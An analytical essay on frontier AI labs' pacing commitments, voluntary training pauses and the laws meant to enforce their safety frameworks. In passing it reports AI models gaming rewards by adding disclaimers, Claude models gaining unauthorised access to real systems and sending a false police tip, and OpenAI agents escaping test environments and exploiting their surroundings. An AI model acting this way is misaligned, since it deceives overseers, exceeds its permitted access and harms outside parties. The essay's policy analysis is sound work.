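Two weeks after Trump's remark, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a joint commitment with him, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving it legal force.

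All six companies accepted the Accord's terms on the same day, so none had to go first. But those terms concern how each company supervises itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Companies can agree to audits more easily than to a slower pace, because a lab that pays for audits when its rival doesn't loses some money and staff time but barely falls behind. The Accord could still make a later agreement on pace easier, since a joint limit would need people inside each company who could check compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) counts the Accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

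### Finding a limit that rivals can check

A joint limit also needs a measure that means the same thing in every lab. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company published its own current figures and said it expected them to change if labs coordinated on pacing.

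On 22 November, OpenAI proposed something closer to an actual limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends tracking perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower number means a better model. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors see where the company stood, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

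Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. This would be an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity is between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

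The labs may not have long to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, a model series would take about seven weeks to cross Pachocki's window, compared with about eleven months at the old rate. Most of the acceleration came before Altman endorsed pacing in September, so it doesn't show that he broke his word, but the published trend shows no sign of a slowdown.

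The measure is also hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim, a LessWrong user, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens (the small pieces a model predicts one at a time) than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. The labs could correct for this by agreeing on a common unit and test text, and Pachocki left room for other measurements.

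Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and warned of three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. He also explained that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that then teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. A lab that had reached a limit based on loss alone could therefore keep improving its models in the later stage.

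A limit on computing power instead would be no easier for outsiders to monitor. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

Evidence that would reassure a rival may also help that rival compete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so an intermediary can solve part of the problem if competitors trust its summary. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access might not settle whether a lab has slowed down.

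### Whether anyone's condition has been met

| Who | What they have offered | Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | None | Work with them has begun |
| Anthropic | A 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | None | Announced on 30 November as an experiment |
| Anthropic | A slowdown or temporary pause | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | Not met |
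| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators | None stated | Altman promised them in September |
| OpenAI | Common limits on development | Developers agree on the limits and milestones | A proposal |
| Google DeepMind | Support for Amodei's direction | Details to be worked out | No specific promise on pace |
| SpaceXAI | Musk's endorsement of Amodei | None stated | No specific promise on pace |
| The six Accord signatories | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None | Voluntary |

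No lab is publicly known to have slowed down because a rival did. The steps labs have taken were unilateral. Even Anthropic's training delay did not depend on what competitors were doing. It was meant to buy time for security and alignment work, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The 14-day wait is a small response to Sacks's dare. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once runaway self-improvement begins, six more generations of Claude will bring AI to a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days, or less if anyone catches up on the delayed work afterwards. Anthropic calls the wait a first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that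 it could grow longer. The wait is useful for a joint slowdown because other labs could copy it without an agreement.

The first half of one of the RSP's conditions may already be met. The commitment for when Anthropic is in the lead applies to "highly capable" models, and in version 3.0 Anthropic said that its threshold for automated research was meant to reflect the same definition. Anthropic declared that threshold met in November based on models it expects to build, but the commitment also covers models it will "imminently" develop, so those models could count.

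The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is true, Anthropic could lead from now on without ever being far enough ahead for the commitment to apply.

The offer of a joint pause has also become harder to interpret. In June the Anthropic Institute said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. The two positions are compatible if he meant a general halt and the Institute meant a short, verified one. But a company gives up little by promising to join a pause it considers infeasible.

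Amodei made one promise that doesn't mention rivals. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Competitors can't prevent that condition from being met, but only Anthropic can say whether it has been.

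## Checking whether a lab that held back was enforcing its own framework

Outsiders can't test Amodei's promise to stop, but they can look at the times labs have already held back. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards, limited a release or paused some of their work at least nine times without a government telling them to. A lab may do this because its framework requires it, because something has just gone wrong, or because a cautious launch suits its business. Such restraint is good evidence that the lab will keep its next promise under the framework only if the framework required it.

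### Four questions

1. **Did the lab write the trigger down beforehand?** If not, it has shown caution, but not that it follows its own rules.
2. **Did it act without being forced?** An order settles this question. A public accident makes it harder to answer, because carrying on as before may then cost more than stopping.
3. **Did it bear a real cost?** Lost sales and delayed training count. Switching on safeguards that were already finished hardly does.
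4. **Could outsiders see the trigger and the response?** Otherwise the lab is the only witness to its own good behaviour.

The question about cost matters more than it may seem. Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to be firm or to pause only when pausing is cheap. (These numbers are invented.) A firm lab carries out a required two-week pause 95 percent of the time, and the other kind does so 80 percent of the time. After seeing such a pause, the reader should put the chance that the lab is firm at

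(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 54 percent

That is barely more than before. If the pause lasts six months, and the two kinds of lab would pause that long 90 percent and 10 percent of the time, respectively, the answer is 90 percent.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It presented the safeguards as a proactive step that the RSP allowed. But the RSP put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so it probably required the safeguards, and Anthropic complied.

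The safeguards were substantial. Besides the classifiers against jailbreaks, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

Anthropic reported that the protections only moderately increased its computing costs. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing while its best model was still Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. The protections were ready when the trigger came, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But Anthropic never had to choose between waiting for safeguards and releasing Opus 4 without them, so the case can't show whether it would have delayed the model. Anthropic had also narrowed the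 security standard eight days before activating the protections.

OpenAI has done similar things. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company set out extra safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, it also had most of the safeguards ready, but not the one at issue in the Midas Project's complaint.

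### Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to about 50 organisations, which used it to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic didn't sell the model to the public.

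Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision to hold it back "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had no threshold for cyberattacks. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one person took the footnote to mean that the "RSP has failed to gate this release". A commenter replied that Anthropic might only have meant that the model posed a specific danger, not the general one the policy was written for. Both can be true. Anthropic held back because of a danger its framework didn't cover, so its restraint is evidence of good judgement but not of how well the framework works.

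The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its best model. On 2 June it gave about 150 more organisations access. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Ten days later, Claude Fable 5 was already on sale with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the June release as a safer version of Mythos and quotes an Anthropic executive calling the company "deliberately more conservative". The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for less than it had implied. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic had never written down what the safeguards had to achieve.

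Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic also held its first 24-hour alignment review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. That internal release took place on 24 February, the day the new RSP took effect. The new policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how such a model changed its risk assessment, and the post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed the deadline. If so, Anthropic fell short of its policy's publication requirement, even though it went beyond the policy in handling the release.

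Anthropic has kept the version without those safeguards, Mythos 5.1, restricted to approved Glasswing partners since releasing it on 1 September. But outsiders may have seen less of it than of its predecessors. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a *Financial Times* report that the UK's AI Security Institute did not get the model before launch, while comparable American organisations did.

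### The training pauses of summer 2026

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had become the second leading lab to reveal a training pause, after OpenAI. Both companies stopped only part of their work, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

| Lab | What it paused | How long | Stated reason | Did it cite its framework? |
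|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | To secure its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, alongside the break-in |
| OpenAI | Work on the model Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, with much still paused on 18 August | Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Yes |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence that its safeguards and alignment training worked | Yes, alongside the break-in |
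| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for its own tests, and until some time in August for outside ones | Claude had broken into real systems during tests | No |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | To build monitoring that can step in at once | No |

The two-week training pause that OpenAI reported is the closest any lab has publicly come to pausing under its own framework. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused development over safety.

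But OpenAI did less than its framework describes. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, and OpenAI was still rewriting its rules on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On a plain reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, but it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls.

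OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that on 7 August it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and it did not publicly confirm this until 1 September. The second is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, so the list of controls it published on 7 August might have been enough to end it. If the second defence holds, the commitment to halt is weak, because OpenAI can end a halt by publishing a list. The framework separately requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

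It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI slowed down because of its threshold or because of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the two-week pause came after the break-in and was meant to secure the company's training systems. Astra had no part in the break-in, so the threshold alone might have led to some restraint, but nobody can know how much OpenAI would have paused without the break-in. OpenAI's first safety pause came only after the break-in, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings,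 and were sometimes rewarded for it.

OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The largest run restarted three weeks after the Astra announcement, four days before OpenAI declared the model Critical and its safeguards good enough for release. The expense and delay are real for a company of this size, but small compared with the months-long pause that critics doubt any lab would carry out.

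Anthropic's pauses had no written trigger. The RSP allowed them but didn't require them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, because an outside tester had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Five days later the UK institute reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains the pauses as a response to these events and mentions no RSP threshold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails.

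Outsiders also learned of the training pause only when most of it was over, so they could not have objected if Anthropic had ended it early. They may learn more about the incidents themselves, because Anthropic gave METR at least eight weeks to investigate those it had disclosed in July, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information.

### Restraint that nobody saw

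The August post also reveals that Anthropic had held back earlier in the year without telling the public. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its rewards, for example by piling on disclaimers to look honest. In April it froze for about a month all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks models train on. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. In a separate security drive that began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

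These steps count in Anthropic's favour, because it took them before any public embarrassment and the security drive in particular must have been expensive. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to take them. A model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product, and a company whose model can find flaws in almost any software is an attractive target for thieves. The steps are therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a loss purely to protect other people. Other labs may have taken similar steps without mentioning them, so the public record may be incomplete.

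### October and November 2026

In August, Anthropic decided to run hacking tests without internet access by default. On 9 October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a post by Anthropic, explains that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported.

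The suspension makes some tests less realistic, but it doesn't keep a product off the market. It again followed incidents rather than the crossing of a threshold, and the people affected could not know what had triggered it until Anthropic told them.

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model, announced in November, could be more expensive. Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met that same month, but the current RSP requires no delay at that threshold unless one of its conditions about rivals holds, so Anthropic chose this pause and could have chosen a shorter one. Under the 2023 policy, the delay might have been a consequence of meeting the threshold.

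### When the government held the models back

The Commerce Department, rather than a lab, imposed the most drastic restriction of 2026. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on the company that receives it. Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, or gave any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

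Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered only foreigners, but the company cut off every customer to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The response was costly and public, but it fails the other tests. Anthropic was obeying an order, and the government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. Neither Anthropic nor its customers could have looked up beforehand what would trigger the order.

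OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 is less clear-cut, because the government requested it rather than ordering it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the two episodes as parts of what amounts to a licensing system. A lab can refuse a request in theory, but it seldom will when the government can shut off its best models with a letter. OpenAI's agreement therefore shouldn't count as self-restraint either.

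The June order took a model away from customers who already had it, which none of the labs' own decisions did. Labs have restricted models before a general release and paused work that customers never saw. Outsiders still have no example of a lab withdrawing a product because its framework required it.

### Accidents and thresholds

| Case | Trigger written beforehand? | Unforced? | Real cost? | Visible to outsiders? |
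|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 for Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Small | Mostly |
| OpenAI: High safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, but one safeguard disputed | Yes | Small | Mostly |
| Anthropic: limited release of Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, about two months of general sales | Yes |
| Anthropic: freeze on training environments, April 2026 | No | Yes | Some | No, disclosed in August |
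| OpenAI: two-week training pause, summer 2026 | No | Partly, after a public break-in | Some | Partly |
| OpenAI: Astra work held back, August 2026 | Yes, but it did less than the text says | Mostly | Some | Mostly |
| Anthropic: training and test pauses, summer 2026 | No | Partly, after incidents | Some | Only afterwards |
| Anthropic: no live internet in evaluations, October 2026 | No | Partly, after incidents | Small | Partly |
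| Anthropic: training delay, November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, at least six weeks | Partly |
| *Government: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, June 2026* | No | No | Yes, 19 days without either model | Response only |
| *Government: limited release of GPT-5.6, 2026* | No | No | Some | Partly |

None of the nine voluntary cases passes all four tests cleanly, though Astra comes closest. A written threshold applied in three cases, and in two of those the lab only had to switch on safeguards it had already built. Four cases involved a pause or delay in training, but only Astra's had a written trigger, and even that one came weeks after the industry's most alarming accident to date.

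So far, labs have stopped work mainly because of something they had just seen their models do, and rarely because a model reached a threshold set in advance. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly names the Hugging Face break-in first among the reasons for the shift in opinion that September. An accident puts pressure on a lab because outsiders are already watching and a second one would be much harder to excuse. Crossing a threshold in an unreleased model's test results creates no such pressure unless the lab publishes them.

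Some people who welcomed the summer pauses disliked this pattern. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a success but asked labs to act "proactively" next time. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The pattern is partly what a good framework would produce. If a threshold makes a lab build its safeguards early, the lab doesn't have to pause when a model crosses it, as with Opus 4. Counting only pauses therefore gives too little credit to preparation. But a lab that never pauses may instead be judging its own models leniently, and the two cases look alike from outside.

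The cases are also too few to support much of a conclusion. Someone who started with no idea how often labs act on a written threshold, and generously counted all three threshold cases as full successes, could say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is between about 40 and 99 percent. Even this overstates what the cases show, because they aren't a random sample. Labs publicise their restraint and may never reveal a threshold they ignored. All nine cases also come from two companies that watch each other closely. Anthropic looked for its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and both were reportedly preparing to go public while competing to look careful.

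A much more informative case would be a lab whose model crosses a published threshold in a quiet month, when the lab's safeguards are six months from ready and a rival is close behind. No lab is publicly known to have faced that situation with a pause commitment still in force.

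## Writing commitments that outsiders can enforce

Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February 2026 because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now give regulators some power to hold labs to their commitments, and a few labs have let in outside reviewers. Regulators and reviewers can hold a lab only to something definite, so how much they can do depends on the wording of its framework.

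### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the company's response to safety incidents.

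New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and then amended to resemble SB 53, applies from 2027. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Its code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a lab to show it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter, and Meta refused.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
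|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, write a framework, follow it and give it to the regulator |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
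| May the lab rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must explain the change to the regulator and still meet the code |
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

The legislation tracker PolicyRisk notes that only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Those penalties are tiny compared with the cost of a pause. In the earlier invented example of a lab deciding whether to pause, each month of delay cost $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation equals the cost of less than an hour and a half of delay. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, but even that would have equaled the cost of only about 14 hours of delay.

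An EU fine could change the lab's decision. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the lab would pause if it expected to be fined more than $2 billion when caught. A fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover would reach that amount at a turnover of about $67 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost a large lab more than the fine.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its pause commitment, but it did not prevent the change. The law requires a company that drops a promise to publish the new text with a short reason, and Anthropic did so on the day the new text took effect. Anthropic's own policy requires publication by that date, which is stricter than the 30 days the law allows.

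It isn't clear that SB 53 covers the RSP. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 3.0 that it would address statutory requirements in separate compliance frameworks, to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had recently published one, called the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic uses that document to satisfy the law, a promise that appears only in the RSP is much harder for the attorney general to enforce. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab can't safely advertise a voluntary policy that it is ignoring, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anyone relying on a promise should check which of a lab's documents contains it.

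### Enforcement so far

No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The most important case so far concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. California opened a formal investigation in August 2026. It served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued OpenAI seven weeks later.

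The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames OpenAI's choices and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training and testing experimental models, although it had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

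California sued under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) breaks down the claims and lists none under SB 53, a newer law that seems to fit a company that ignores its own safety policies.

The state hasn't said why, but a likely reason is that SB 53 is narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the categories of critical safety incident that developers must report. Most require that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialized. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories to cover only incidents that caused actual harm, according to the State Assembly analysis. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the state did not consider the Hugging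 Face break-in serious enough to meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake. He has a point, because a warning system most needs to catch near misses.

The older laws let the state rely on anything OpenAI told the public, whether or not it appeared in a framework. Their penalties are even smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, each entity would owe $200,000. A court could count differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled, and arrive at a much larger total.

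The injunction California wants matters more than the money, because it would order OpenAI to change its practices, though the state hasn't specified the changes in much detail. Other states have also sued OpenAI, including eight that filed on 14 October. According to Vinyas, some of the requests in these suits would stop the development of new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. If a court agreed, it would impose a pause that OpenAI never promised, and an outsider would decide when it ends.

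A judge may reject these allegations. The case also shows how much an enforcer depends on the company for evidence. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubts that the suit will move fast enough to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before trial.

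In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophe against them and argues that they have no realistic plan to prevent it. The nonprofits can't collect SB 53's penalties, so they also turned to the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the disaster they are worried about hasn't happened.

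### Does enforcement reward vague words?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules gives the company a reason to write rules too vague to break. A lab could be fined for breaking a promise to pause at a stated test score, but not for breaking a promise to take "appropriate measures". OpenAI responded to the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that its own wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it later. After that dispute, a cautious lawyer would advise other labs to promise less.

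SB 53 sets the minimum content of a lab's framework only by topic. A lab has to describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it may set them wherever it likes. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

The EU code goes further. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in advance and may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable under those criteria. Their security must account for insiders, including some that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out. In most cases they must also let independent evaluators test the model. They still choose what level of risk is acceptable, but they must justify the choice to a regulator that can reject it. The public may see less than in California, because signatories need only publish a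 summary of the framework, and only where that helps reduce the risk.

Wiener's earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have avoided the problem by barring a developer from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer had written in its own policy. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than "appropriate", but a court would have decided what it meant. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

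Writing thresholds into law has its own drawback, because a legislature can't update them as fast as models improve. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions, according to a California Legislature analysis. The objection about vague frameworks is strong against SB 53 as it stands and weaker against the EU code, under which a vague framework would itself be a breach.

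### Reviewers and auditors

An outside reviewer can make outsiders more likely to learn of a breach, though it can't fine anyone. Anthropic's RSP has required a review of some Risk Reports since version 3.0, on fairly strict terms. The reviewing organisation must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic may redact only what the law or its legal rights require, and the reviewer publishes its view of the reasoning, the risks and the company's other redactions.

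The timing of the review is weaker, because the reviewer's comments may arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board. The reviewer receives the report within a week of its going to the board and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board sees the report, and that it may require this later.

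The company also promises that a third party will review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. That review excludes "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time and had the right signatures even if the reports' conclusions were wrong.

By December 2026, METR had published at least three assessments of Anthropic. It reviewed the section on automated research in the February and August Risk Reports, and in October it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR exposed the flaws in the staff survey about Opus 4.6, which outsiders could not have done from the public documents alone. But Anthropic could veto publication of the first review. Under the RSP, a reviewer must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish its concerns. Those terms bind Anthropic only when a review is compulsory,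 and it could keep the veto because this one was voluntary.

Anthropic may soon have to commission a full review. It declared in November that its automated research threshold had been met, and its next Risk Report is due by February 2027. The review is compulsory if that report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. The company's own officers and trustees decide whether the omissions are important enough to require one, although many employees see the complete report and could object.

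Those employees may be the best-informed enforcers. Under the RSP they can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one executive who receives them must not work under the officer in charge of the policy. The board hears about the reports every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

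Outside auditors will soon be more common. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the six companies that signed the White House Accord had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the auditors have to check. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a bad result. An audit under the Accord will help outsiders only if the auditor can publish its findings or a regulator reads them.

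### How governments get around red lines

In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman argues that when governments gain ground in a crisis without starting a war, they often do it by working around an opponent's red lines instead of defying them. A red line is easier to get around if it is imprecise, has gaps, or is hard to verify.

Altman's main case is Berlin, where each side found an option between doing nothing and starting a war. In June 1948 Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into the western half of the city. The Western powers would have had to use force first to get through. Instead they flew in food and coal for almost a year. To stop the flights, the Soviets would have had to shoot down unarmed aircraft.

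Obama's red line in Syria was imprecise. In 2012 he described it as "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" moving around or being used, but Syria's first attacks were small. In 2014, Russia made verification difficult by seizing Crimea with soldiers who wore no insignia and denying for weeks that they were Russian. By the time everyone was sure, Russia controlled the peninsula.

The same weaknesses occur in safety frameworks. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" minimise a risk is imprecise. Anthropic's RSP had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities in that area. Almost every capability threshold is hard to verify, because the lab holds the model and the test results. Unlike a government, which usually has to find the weak points in a line its opponent drew, a lab draws its own line and may benefit from drawing it badly.

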